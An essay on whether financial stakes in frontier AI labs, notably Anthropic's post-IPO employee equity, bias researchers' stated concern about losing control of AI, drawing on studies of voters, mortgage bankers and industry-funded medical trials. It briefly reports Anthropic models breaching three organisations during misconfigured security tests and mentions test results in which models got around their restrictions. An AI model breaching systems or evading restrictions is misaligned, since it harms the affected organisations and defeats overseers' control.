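# Do financial stakes in frontier AI labs bias researchers' concern about loss of control?

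## What financial stake do researchers at frontier labs have, and how could it affect what they say?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their researchers own or expect to own shares in their employer, and some of these same researchers warn that the systems they are building could escape human control. Critics suspect the warnings serve regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to benefit the regulated firms instead of the public, because alarm about AI can lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Others think the money biases researchers in the opposite direction, since people who stand to make a fortune from a company will find reasons to think its products are manageable.

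Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' or society's wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). This was a small and temporary instance of loss of control, but Anthropic later cited recent cybersecurity incidents in its share prospectus as an example of what autonomous AI can lead to (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

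### How the labs pay

A financial stake in a lab is what a person could gain or lose depending on how well the lab does, through shares, options, salary or career prospects. Salary is the simplest part, and it is now probably a minor one for many long-serving staff. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that in May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative post at $140,000 to $190,000 a year plus equity, which the company described as a major part of total pay.

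The equity mostly takes two forms. An option is a right to buy a share later at a preset price. The average preset price across Anthropic's outstanding options is $2.91, so a holder who can sell at $83 (the price at which the company went public) gains about $80 a share. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions. Both usually vest, meaning the employee earns them on a schedule, usually by staying in the job. Like other shareholders, researchers with equity have a reason to want a high share price. Unvested equity also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with their employer, because they typically lose it if they quit.

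While a company is private, its shares have no open market, so an employee can be rich on paper for years without being able to spend any of that wealth. Tender offers, which are arranged sales in which employees may sell some of their shares, relieve this a little. Anthropic completed one in April 2026, in which selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Seven months later, those shares were worth more than three times as much. Two colleagues with identical grants could therefore have had very different stakes by the end of the year, depending on how many shares each sold in April.

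Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell freely, and the co-founders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). As an exception, staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. The share price fell to $73.85 on 25 November and then climbed to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Over those eight days, the pre-tax value of 100,000 options at the average preset price rose from roughly $7.1 million to $11.9 million.

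OpenAI is still private. It filed for a listing in June 2026 and hoped to list within the year, but now aims for the first half of 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI's staff therefore have a large and uncertain payout ahead of them, while Anthropic's have already received part of theirs.

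Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. Those shares have traded publicly for years, and their price also depends on search advertising, video and cloud computing, so the same AI news should change a DeepMind researcher's wealth by a smaller proportion than an OpenAI researcher's. But *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg figure that Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, so DeepMind researchers gain slightly when that rival lab does well. Their salaries and career prospects also still depend on their employer.

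### What the stakes are worth

Two valuations of Anthropic circulate, and they differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because one counts only existing shares and the other adds shares the company has promised, including staff options and restricted stock units. At the offer price of $83, the first was about $1.1 trillion and the second about $1.5 trillion. CNA's figure of $1.63 trillion for 3 December evidently counts only existing shares. Including the promised shares at the same price would bring it to about $2.2 trillion.

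OpenAI's valuation is less clear. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, put it at $1.25 trillion in the company's latest financing. But a few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was still struggling to fill that round, after first seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). The last round that OpenAI had definitely closed, in March 2026, valued it at $852 billion, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*.

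Only Anthropic offers a solid basis for estimating what employees hold, because it had to publish a prospectus. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that at the end of September 2026 the company had promised 1.77 billion shares through options and 1.03 billion through restricted units. At $83 each, these shares are worth $232.5 billion, or nearly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Subtracting the roughly $5 billion that option holders must pay for their shares lowers this average only slightly, but the average has more serious problems.

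Much of the money is still conditional. Option holders had $119 billion in paper gains at the end of September, of which $73 billion had vested, and the holders of restricted units had not yet met their service condition when the shares began trading. By a rough calculation, a little under 40% of the combined pool of options and restricted units had vested. The pool excludes any shares that employees already own outright, which would make their total stake larger.

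The average also hides how unevenly the equity is spread. Anthropic had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its current staff joined after that. Options it granted up to 2023 let employees buy shares at an average price of 52 cents, and the people who hold them stand to gain the most. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 employees have more than $100 million each and that 96% of the staff have more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million in vested equity, before tax. Its figure is lower partly because it leaves out unvested awards. Both estimates come from models, and Anthropic's filing does not disclose what individual employees stand to receive. Neither estimate separates researchers from sales or support staff, so neither shows how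 much researchers hold.

No comparable figure appears to be public for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's $44 million is not a reliable estimate for either.

Many at Anthropic have also promised to give away some of this wealth, but a donor who cares about the cause still wants the shares to be worth a lot. The seven co-founders, each worth about $19.9 billion at the listing, have pledged 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026). Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares and have the company match the gift three to one, while later hires get a smaller match, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. If the company matches in shares, each share pledged at three to one gives the cause four shares, so the pledge may well increase a committed donor's stake in the share price.

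Anthropic itself treats financial interest as something that could cloud judgement. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, is supposed to consist of "financially disinterested trustees". This precaution doesn't show whether money has biased anyone's views.

### Four parts of a gap

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a message that named losing control over increasingly powerful systems among the risks of AI. He promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and release, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Critics could read the message as salesmanship, while admirers could read it as a warning he gave even though it might lower the value of his own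 shares. We can't tell from the message which reading is right, and comparing the average lab researcher with the average outsider has the same problem.

Suppose a survey asks for the probability, in per cent, that people will lose control of advanced AI. Call the average answer from lab researchers L and the average from other researchers O. The gap L − O then splits into four parts:

gap = selection + difference in information + motivated belief + strategic statement

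To see what each part means, imagine three more averages for the same lab researchers who answered the survey. A is what they would have answered had they never joined a lab. B is what they would answer knowing everything they have learned inside, but with an outsider's finances. C is what they would answer if their stake had shaped their beliefs and they spoke as candidly as outsiders do. Then:

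L − O = (A − O) + (B − A) + (C − B) + (L − C)

The intermediate averages cancel, so the sum is exact. Each part can be positive or negative. Because each part is a difference from how outsiders behave, the sum also accounts for outsiders' own interests, such as a grant for safety research. Four hypothetical researchers may help illustrate this, assuming the average outsider answers 20%.

**Selection** (A − O) is a difference caused by who joins, stays or answers, rather than by how membership changes them. Ines put the risk at 35% as a doctoral student and took a job at a lab because she wanted to work on the problem. She still puts it at 35%. Her estimate raises the lab's average, but neither the lab nor its shares changed her mind.

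**Difference in information** (B − A) comes from what people see at work. Tomasz's estimate was 20% when he arrived, and it rose to 30% after he spent a year reading unpublished test results in which models got around their restrictions. If a professor with no shares would have moved as much after reading the same results, then 30% is evidence-driven concern, meaning the level that a disinterested person with the same information would hold. If the tests had gone well, he might have dropped to 10%, which would also have been evidence-driven.

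**Motivated belief** (C − B) is a sincere belief shifted by what the holder would gain or prefer to be true. Ruth, who has several million dollars in unvested options, read the same test results as Tomasz. She concluded that the tests were badly designed, and says 15%. She sincerely believes that figure, but she checked the alarming results for flaws more carefully than the reassuring ones.

**Strategic statement** (L − C) is the gap between what a speaker believes and what he says when he knowingly misstates his belief because he expects to benefit. Karim privately thinks 30%, but he writes 15% because he suspects that his manager will see the answers. If he were instead hoping, for example, for a licensing law that would hurt competitors, he might write 45%.

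The parts are less distinct in practice than in the algebra. If Ruth's options also make her less inclined to open the alarming reports, the effect could count as information or as motivation. It seems more sensible to call it motivation, since the stake caused it, but that is a convention.

A survey that reports only L and O gives one number for four unknowns. The invented figures below, in percentage points, show how little a reader can infer from that number.

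| What the stake does | Selection | Information | Motivated belief | Strategic statement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Raises stated concern | 0 | 0 | +4 | +6 | +10 |
| Lowers stated concern | +15 | +5 | −7 | −3 | +10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises stated concern | −6 | −2 | +5 | +3 | 0 |
| Lowers stated concern | +9 | +3 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

Lab researchers could be more worried than outsiders even if their shares make them less worried than they would otherwise be. If the two groups report the same level of concern, the shares could still be having an effect, because the researchers may have been more worried than outsiders when they joined and then talked themselves down to about the same level.

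Working at a lab is also a poor measure of having a large stake in it. Grouping researchers by employer puts an engineer who joined Anthropic in 2022 with one who joined in October 2026, even if their stakes differ greatly. It also counts a professor who left a lab with vested shares as an outsider, though she may have a larger stake than most current employees. Since 19 November, any academic with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares as well. A survey would have to ask respondents what they own to account for these differences, and no survey of AI researchers' views on loss of control appears to have done so.

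## Would a stake make researchers overstate the risk or understate it?

Without data on what researchers own, people have mostly argued about whether a stake would lead researchers to overstate the risk or understate it, and there are decent arguments for both. Some of the disagreement comes from treating all shareholders alike, even though a chief executive giving a speech and an engineer filling in an anonymous survey would gain very different amounts from exaggerating.

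### Why a shareholder might play the risk down

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) argued that people find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe when their careers, funding and stock options depend on developing it freely. He said they fear that any initial concession will lead to extra safety costs, slower progress and perhaps a moratorium or ban. He compared AI developers to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and to the oil companies that rejected concerns about fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better".

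This comparison conflates strategic statements with motivated beliefs. An oil company that knew better was misleading people, but a developer who can't bring herself to see the danger believes what she says. Yampolskiy's conflict-of-interest argument also relies on these parallels rather than on measurements of AI researchers, and it fits some of today's lab leaders badly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone trying to keep regulators calm would presumably have given a lower number.

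The financial premise looks sounder. Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious safety incident at any lab could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business, as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that its safety stance could bring political backlash, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That backlash could include investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Shareholders could also punish Anthropic. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts might mark the company down as slow and "too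 safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

### Why a shareholder might play it up

The opposite argument is that warnings of danger help sell the technology. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology powerful enough to wipe out civilisation will seem able to handle a customer's email. He allows that the risks may be real and the people warning about them sincere, but says a warning advertises the product whether or not the speaker intends it to. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) adds that status is also a motive, because insiders who say their product could end humanity are also saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment.

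The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* traces the use of doomsday hype as marketing back to 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous to release. OpenAI eventually released it, and the main result was more curiosity about the company. The column also cites research since the 1940s that found an argument can be more persuasive when the speaker admits its weaknesses, especially to a sceptical audience.

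Other versions of the argument concern lenders, recruits and rivals:

- OpenAI and Anthropic need to convince creditors that they can contain their spending, and existential risk gives them a respectable reason to spend less, according to Judge, in *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*.
- Warnings may attract staff who care about safety. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, an online publication. But he resigned in September with a viral post accusing the industry of gambling with people's lives, so recruits like him can turn out to be expensive.
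- Warnings may lead to rules that rivals find harder to meet. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, sees safety and support for regulation as part of Anthropic's brand, and notes that the company has endorsed some bills and opposed others.

Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that if the warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. Politicians have responded to Anthropic researchers by calling for hearings and pauses, just when the labs have to grow quickly to justify their valuations. I think this reply and Serazio's argument can both be right.

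A stake could push researchers either way, because a single warning could make customers more eager to buy the product and also make a pause in development more likely. Which way it pushes depends largely on what the speaker asks for. When Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for anyone but a few vetted companies, it advertised the model without asking anyone to stop building similar ones. A call for every lab to stop is much harder to explain as a sales pitch.

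Anthropic's prospectus offers a rough check on whether the company overstates the danger to impress investors, because it was written mainly for them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company downplayed the danger "quite a lot" and tried to sound as normal as possible. If so, Anthropic softened its message for investors instead of exaggerating to impress them. But this is one close reader's judgement, and he takes the danger very seriously himself. The filing spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks, but companies have legal reasons to disclose risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, saying that sprawling lists are common. We can therefore learn little about salesmanship from the page count.

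### What one warning is worth

All of these effects fall on the company as a whole, and a researcher receives only her own small part of them. Suppose she holds $10 million in shares, that a favourable law would raise the company's value by 5%, and that her public warning makes the law 0.01 percentage points likelier to pass. These numbers are invented, but the method is general:

expected gain = value of holding × rise in value if the law passes × increase in the probability that it passes

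For her, this is $10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = $50.

An executive with $10 billion in shares, whose speech makes the same law one percentage point more likely, can expect to gain $10,000,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = $5 million. That is 100,000 times her gain, because he has 1,000 times her shares and 100 times her influence. If she had his influence but kept her own shares, she would gain only $5,000.

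If she has $5 million in unvested shares, a one in 100,000 chance that the warning gets her fired would also cancel out her $50. An anonymous survey gives her much less influence than a public warning. In a survey of 500 people, raising her answer from 15% to 45% would move the average by 0.06 percentage points, which is unlikely to sway a legislator. The same arithmetic applies if the law would reduce the share price, so she has almost no financial reason to understate her concern either.

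The executive has a financial incentive, but it is uncertain whether it favors overstating the risk or understating it. If his speech earns him $5 million but also adds one percentage point to the probability of a pause that would cut the company's value by 20%, he loses $20 million in expectation from the pause and is $15 million worse off overall. He would have to be fairly confident about the political effect of his speech before exaggerating the risk for money.

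Some employees have far more influence than the example assumes, as the political response to Anthropic's researchers shows. But that response included calls for pauses, which would probably lower the value of the researchers' shares. Strategic overstatement is therefore more plausible in executives' speeches than in employees' anonymous answers, though this comparison of incentives doesn't show that any executive has exaggerated.

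### When self-deception is cheap

People can hold a motivated belief because it makes them feel better about the future, even if they don't expect it to affect policy. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good outcomes but whose optimism leads them to make worse decisions. When the bias is small, the added pleasure is typically proportional to it, while the harm from worse decisions starts out negligible and grows faster than the bias.

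In a simplified version of the model, someone underestimates a risk by b percentage points. Suppose the comfort benefits her by g × b and the resulting mistakes harm her by ½ × c × b². Her net benefit is largest when b = g/c. If g is 2, her best bias is 4 points when c is 0.5 and 20 points when c is 0.1. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the process that sets this bias as subconscious.

For a lab researcher, c may be quite low, because wrongly concluding that loss of control is unlikely barely changes whether it happens. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, discuss the usual example of voters, who lose little by holding mistaken political opinions because one vote almost never decides an election. They caution that the loss needn't be so small, since people's convictions also affect how others see them and how they see themselves. A researcher's belief also guides some decisions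 whose consequences she does bear, such as whether to quit or how many shares to sell.

An executive's mistakes can do much more damage than a researcher's, but most of that damage would fall on other people, and the executive has more wealth at stake. Motivated belief could therefore affect both the executive's speeches and the researcher's anonymous answers.

Bénabou and Tirole expect the pull to be stronger when someone holds an asset that is hard to sell and would lose value on bad news. Unvested shares and specialised skills are both such assets, so a machine-learning researcher with no shares could still feel some of the same pull. Experiments in other settings support the link between stakes and beliefs. Intelligence may not protect people much from this bias. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which the most numerate people were more prone to self-serving reasoning about politically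 charged subjects, though less prone to it about neutral ones.

The theory mostly suggests that a stake would make researchers complacent about the risk, but it allows for exceptions. Bénabou and Tirole describe a successful student who tells himself that his past exams were easy so that he will work harder for the next one. A safety researcher might likewise find it easier to work long hours if she thinks disaster is close.

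A worried researcher can also justify keeping her job and her shares if she believes that AI is extremely dangerous and that careful people should therefore be the ones building it. Anthropic's official position, which Lansing quotes, is close to this. It may well be correct, but holding it requires little sacrifice. A stake could therefore make a researcher less worried about her own lab's models without making her less worried about AI in general.

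### Repeating the employer's line

Employees may also repeat their bosses' views without considering share prices. Suppose a researcher thinks that contradicting management would reduce her chance of a $200,000 promotion by one percentage point. Her expected loss is $2,000, forty times what she could gain from the warning in the earlier example. A contractor with no shares could face the same pressure.

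The direction of the bias depends on who runs the lab. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its chief executive publicly warns about catastrophe. An ambitious employee there might try to sound worried, but might try to sound relaxed at a lab whose leaders dismissed such warnings.

We can test whether share values or conformity better explains researchers' answers. If the answers depend mainly on share values, colleagues at the same lab should differ according to how much they hold. Conformity should instead produce larger differences between labs than within them, and those differences should shrink when respondents trust that nobody can identify them.

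They might not shrink completely, because employees can come to believe what they repeat. Bénabou and Tirole argue that top managers' misperceptions tend to spread to workers, whose fortunes depend on how those managers handle bad news. They expect shared denial to be most likely when members of a group share a fate and have few ways out, and when the feared event is rare but very bad. A lab whose employees hold unvested shares fits much of this description, although AI researchers can usually find another job.

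### Interests that don't depend on a lab's shares

Academics can also have an interest in how seriously people take the risk. Yampolskiy recounts that after he and a co-author published work on deliberately malevolent AI, senior researchers contacted them with concerns about its effect on funding for AI research. A professor with no shares in an AI lab may therefore prefer that people worry less. But a professor whose grants pay for safety research has the opposite interest, and so does Yampolskiy, whose field gains standing when people take the risk seriously.

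Organisations that campaign about AI risk would struggle to raise money if their donors stopped believing in the risk. Individuals can also gain from speaking up, and Big Technology lists podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups as examples. These could easily be worth more to a researcher with modest equity than any effect of her warning on the share price, but probably not to one who would forfeit millions by leaving.

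The people who dismiss the warnings also have interests at stake. Newsbeast reports that heads of other technology companies have objected to Amodei's statements, and some of their businesses could lose from strict rules on AI. Pride may matter as well. Yampolskiy quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that some people reject the idea of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans) because it threatens their sense of self-worth. That could apply to a professor, a journalist or a lab engineer, even one who owns no shares.

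## Does a financial stake change beliefs in other fields?

The closest evidence on whether owning shares changes AI researchers' beliefs comes from studies of voters, mortgage bankers and medical researchers. It suggests that financial interests can affect what people conclude, but it is much less clear how often bias is the reason.

### Giving voters shares at random

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) avoided the problem of selection by assigning assets at random. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, they recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters from an internet panel, offered small portfolios to 1,036 and kept the other 309 as a control group. Among those offered portfolios, 414 got Israeli assets, 416 got Palestinian ones, and 206 got vouchers to invest, nearly all of them in an Israeli index fund. Each portfolio was initially worth about $50 or $100. Participants could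 trade up to 10% of their portfolio each week and lost that 10% if they didn't enter a decision, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

In Israel, the left generally favours restarting peace talks and the right is sceptical of them. Peace overtures tend to raise both Israeli and Palestinian share prices, so anyone holding these shares has a small financial reason to vote left.

Voters offered assets moved left, with 30.9% voting for left-wing parties compared with 24.8% of the control group. After adjusting for earlier votes, income, education and other differences, Jha and Shayo put the increase at 5.9 percentage points (standard error 2.3), with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 points. Support for right-wing parties fell by 4.4 points (standard error 2.4), and that interval just includes zero. The study oversampled centrist voters, who change their minds more easily. When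 Jha and Shayo reweighted the sample to match the electorate, the left's gain shrank to 4.3 points and the right's loss grew to 5.1.

Participants probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. Jha and Shayo asked about politics and finance in separate surveys. These were among 110 surveys that panel members received over those two months. When Jha and Shayo asked participants what the study might be about, only one mentioned the election.

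If participants were voting to increase the value of their portfolios, the effect should have disappeared among people who no longer had one. To check this, Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the treatment group the weekend before the election. On a scale where 0 is a vote for the right and 1 is a vote for the left, these people had moved left by about 0.077, compared with 0.038 for those who still held assets on election day. Losses may explain some of the difference, because people who had sold at a loss were more likely to change their vote than those with losses only on paper. Portfolios worth $50 also had almost as much effect as portfolios worth $100.

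Jha and Shayo think participants changed their views about the country's interests instead of voting for their own interests. Treated voters read more financial news and knew more than the control group about the Israeli stock market's recent performance, but not about the parties' platforms. They also tended to predict larger benefits to Israel's economy from a peace agreement, most clearly if they were new to investing, but they didn't expect to be any better off personally. In what they call an exploratory analysis, Jha and Shayo estimate that greater attention to economic issues and higher hopes for the economy together account for about 30% of the increase in support for concessions.

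So learning is a serious alternative to bias as an explanation. A new shareholder might start reading the business pages because of her shares, learn that conflict is expensive, and change her mind because of that evidence. But the shares may also have made her more willing to accept the evidence, and selling them a few days before the vote wouldn't necessarily undo a belief she had formed over several weeks.

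Jha and Shayo surveyed 943 of the participants again a year later, long after they had stopped holding the study's portfolios. Treated participants were still 4.9 points more likely to say they would vote left. Lasting knowledge would explain this, but so would habit or a wish to stay consistent with an earlier vote. We can conclude that owning an asset can change someone's political judgement, but not that the prospect of profit distorted it.

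### Did mortgage bankers see the crash coming?

Yampolskiy's comparison with oil companies suggests that insiders who sound relaxed about a danger may privately know it is serious. Many people suspected this of Wall Street after the 2008 financial crisis. Home prices in 20 large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% by the end of 2011. Banks had helped drive the boom through securitisation, which means bundling mortgages and selling slices of the bundle to investors.

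*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether mid-level managers in mortgage securitization had privately expected a crash, using public records of what they did with their own homes. A manager might talk up the housing market at work to earn a bonus, but fooling himself when he buys a house gains him nothing and could lose him a lot of money.

They took 400 managers from the list of people registered for the industry's main conference in 2006, and compared them with two groups who had no special knowledge of mortgages:

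- 400 equity analysts, who followed large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms and also did well in the boom, so the comparison helps to rule out the effects of a career in finance.
- 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work. They show how other well-paid people behaved.

Managers who expected a crash should have sold homes before it, or at least avoided buying more, but the managers did neither. In 2005, near the top of the market, they made about 12 purchases of a second home or moves to a more expensive one per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts was statistically significant, but the gap with the lawyers wasn't. The gap with the analysts was also wider in Southern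 California than in New York, even though Southern California had the bigger bubble. However, only 52 people contributed to the Southern California comparison.

The managers' timing also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues calculated how each person's housing investments would have performed from 2000 to 2010 if they had kept the homes they started with and never traded. Relative to this benchmark, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Within the securitisation business, people at firms that issued the mortgage bundles did 6 points worse than people at firms that invested in them. This is hard to reconcile with the popular story that the sellers knew the bundles were bad, though the managers' own homes weren't the kind that subprime borrowers bought.

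The results suggest that strategic statement, one of the four parts of the gap, explains little of the average manager's optimism about housing, because people who expect prices to collapse don't usually buy a second home. Managers who bought homes in the boom also tended to sell them quickly in the bust, apparently because they lost their jobs, so they may have misjudged their own future pay as well as the housing market.

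It is much harder to say whether their stake in the boom caused the mistake. Selection could also explain it, if people who were already optimistic about housing were more likely to take jobs in mortgages. The managers may also have had more to spend, since their stated incomes at the time they bought homes rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. (If they had seen their bonuses as temporary, they should have been more cautious relative to their incomes, but they weren't.) Cheng and colleagues also couldn't see whether any managers had bet against housing elsewhere, and they allow that someone who weighed all the available information sensibly might still have missed the bubble.

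Cole, Kanz and Klapper tested whether pay itself distorts judgement by changing commercial bank loan officers' pay schemes while keeping the loans the same. Officers rated the same loans as less risky when their pay scheme penalised bad lending less. Cheng and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that badly designed incentives can distort beliefs. Its design rules out that optimists had chosen the more generous employer, but officers who wanted to approve a loan might have rated it generously to justify the decision. Their pay also depended directly on the loans they approved, whereas a lab researcher's survey answer has almost no effect on her wealth.

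### Who pays for medical research

Medicine has far more evidence, but most of it concerns what researchers publish. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (19% to 51%). If 50 in 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 in 100 sponsored ones would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products worked and low for overall conclusions.

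A sponsor can produce this pattern without changing anyone's beliefs. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Cochrane's reviewers listed several ways to do it, including framing the question, designing the trial, selecting which results to report and spinning the conclusions. Suppose a company tests its drug against a weak competitor and publishes only the trials that go well. A scientist who worked on a published trial could have measured everything honestly and be right to believe her results. The bias would come from the company's choices about which trials to run and which to publish.

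The standard checks for bias don't explain the difference. Cochrane found no gap between sponsored and independent studies in how they randomised patients or followed them up. Sponsored studies were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment).

The conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies, which is the best hint that sponsorship affects judgement. The rate of agreement was 17% lower (confidence interval 2% to 30%), though this comes from only six papers. If a sponsored author draws a more favourable conclusion than an unsponsored author with similar results, the design of the trial can't be the whole explanation. But the sponsored author may be deliberately writing what the sponsor wants to read, so we still can't tell whether sponsorship changes what authors believe or only what they write.

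Companies may also fund trials of more promising treatments, in which case better results wouldn't be a sign of bias. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues reduce this problem in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, a study that pools trials on one question. Their preliminary estimate is a ratio of odds ratios of 0.90 (confidence interval 0.84 to 0.96). An odds ratio below 1 here means that the treatment helps. If independent trials of a drug found an odds ratio of 0.80, commercially funded trials of the same drug would typically find about 0.72, a modest exaggeration of the benefit. The estimate uses only about a fifth of the trials in their database.

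*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* compared cardiovascular trials and found no such effect, with a ratio of 1.01. However, companies had funded 88% of the trials, which left few others to compare them with.

Some researchers object to treating industry funding as a bias in its own right. In *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, Roig-Loscertales (2026) argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown convincingly that funding causes a systematic error in the sponsor's favour. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024) take a similar position on grading individual trials in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*. This position seems sensible when readers can inspect a trial's methods. It is less helpful for a researcher's estimate that the probability of losing control of AI is 15%, because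 the estimate doesn't come with a description of methods that readers can check.

Sponsors also influence trials partly through their own staff. Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* reports that among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding, 59% had authors from industry and 47% had analysts from industry. The sponsored trials typically favoured the sponsor. Many of the industry authors and analysts were in roughly the position of an AI lab researcher who writes about her employer's models.

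A few studies look at authors' own financial interests, which are closer still to a stake in an AI lab. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Of the 22 reviews with at least one author who had financial ties to the food industry, 18 had conclusions favourable to the drinks, compared with one of the nine reviews without such ties. Only four of the 22 reported clearly favourable results, so at least 14 had conclusions more favourable than their own results supported.

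The difference is striking, but the sample is small, and companies may prefer to hire scientists who already like their products. In 13 of the 31 reviews, authors had conflicts of interest they hadn't disclosed in the article. A survey that asks AI researchers what they own may also get incomplete answers.

The evidence is less certain for clinical guidelines, in which experts advise doctors on treatment. A 2020 systematic review, cited in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, found that guidelines with conflicts of interest were 26% more likely to make favourable recommendations. The confidence interval ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely, so the conflicts may have made no difference.

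### What carries over to AI labs

In nearly all of these cases, the stake rewarded optimism. Mortgage managers did well as long as house prices rose, and drug companies make money when their drugs appear to work. If the value of lab shares depends mainly on customers and regulators trusting the technology, these cases suggest that owning shares makes researchers less worried about loss of control. None of these studies covered people who could profit from raising an alarm, so they neither refute nor give much support to the claim that owning shares makes researchers exaggerate the danger.

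The stakes also differ greatly in size. Anthropic's promised shares were worth nearly $44 million per employee at the offer price, about 440,000 times the larger portfolio in the Israeli experiment. We can't assume the effect grows in proportion, and Jha and Shayo found that doubling the portfolio made little difference. If the experiment's shares worked by getting people to follow the economy, a $44 million stake might add very little. But if a chance at great wealth makes people want to believe certain things, portfolios of $50 and $100 were probably too small to show it. Jha and Shayo say that larger stakes could still give people a direct incentive to change their political behaviour.

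Lab researchers would themselves suffer in the catastrophe they might be underestimating, unlike a drug company's shareholders, who needn't take the drug. A researcher can't expect her shares to protect her if people lose control of AI. This gives her a reason to judge the risk carefully, but it may not prevent her from getting it wrong. The mortgage managers had their own money in housing and misjudged it anyway.

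A researcher may be more drawn to a comforting belief than the managers were, because she gains much less from being right. A manager who correctly predicted the crash could have sold his second home and saved a lot of money, but a researcher's belief barely changes whether people lose control of AI. However, fear for her own life or her children's could also push her to study the problem more closely.

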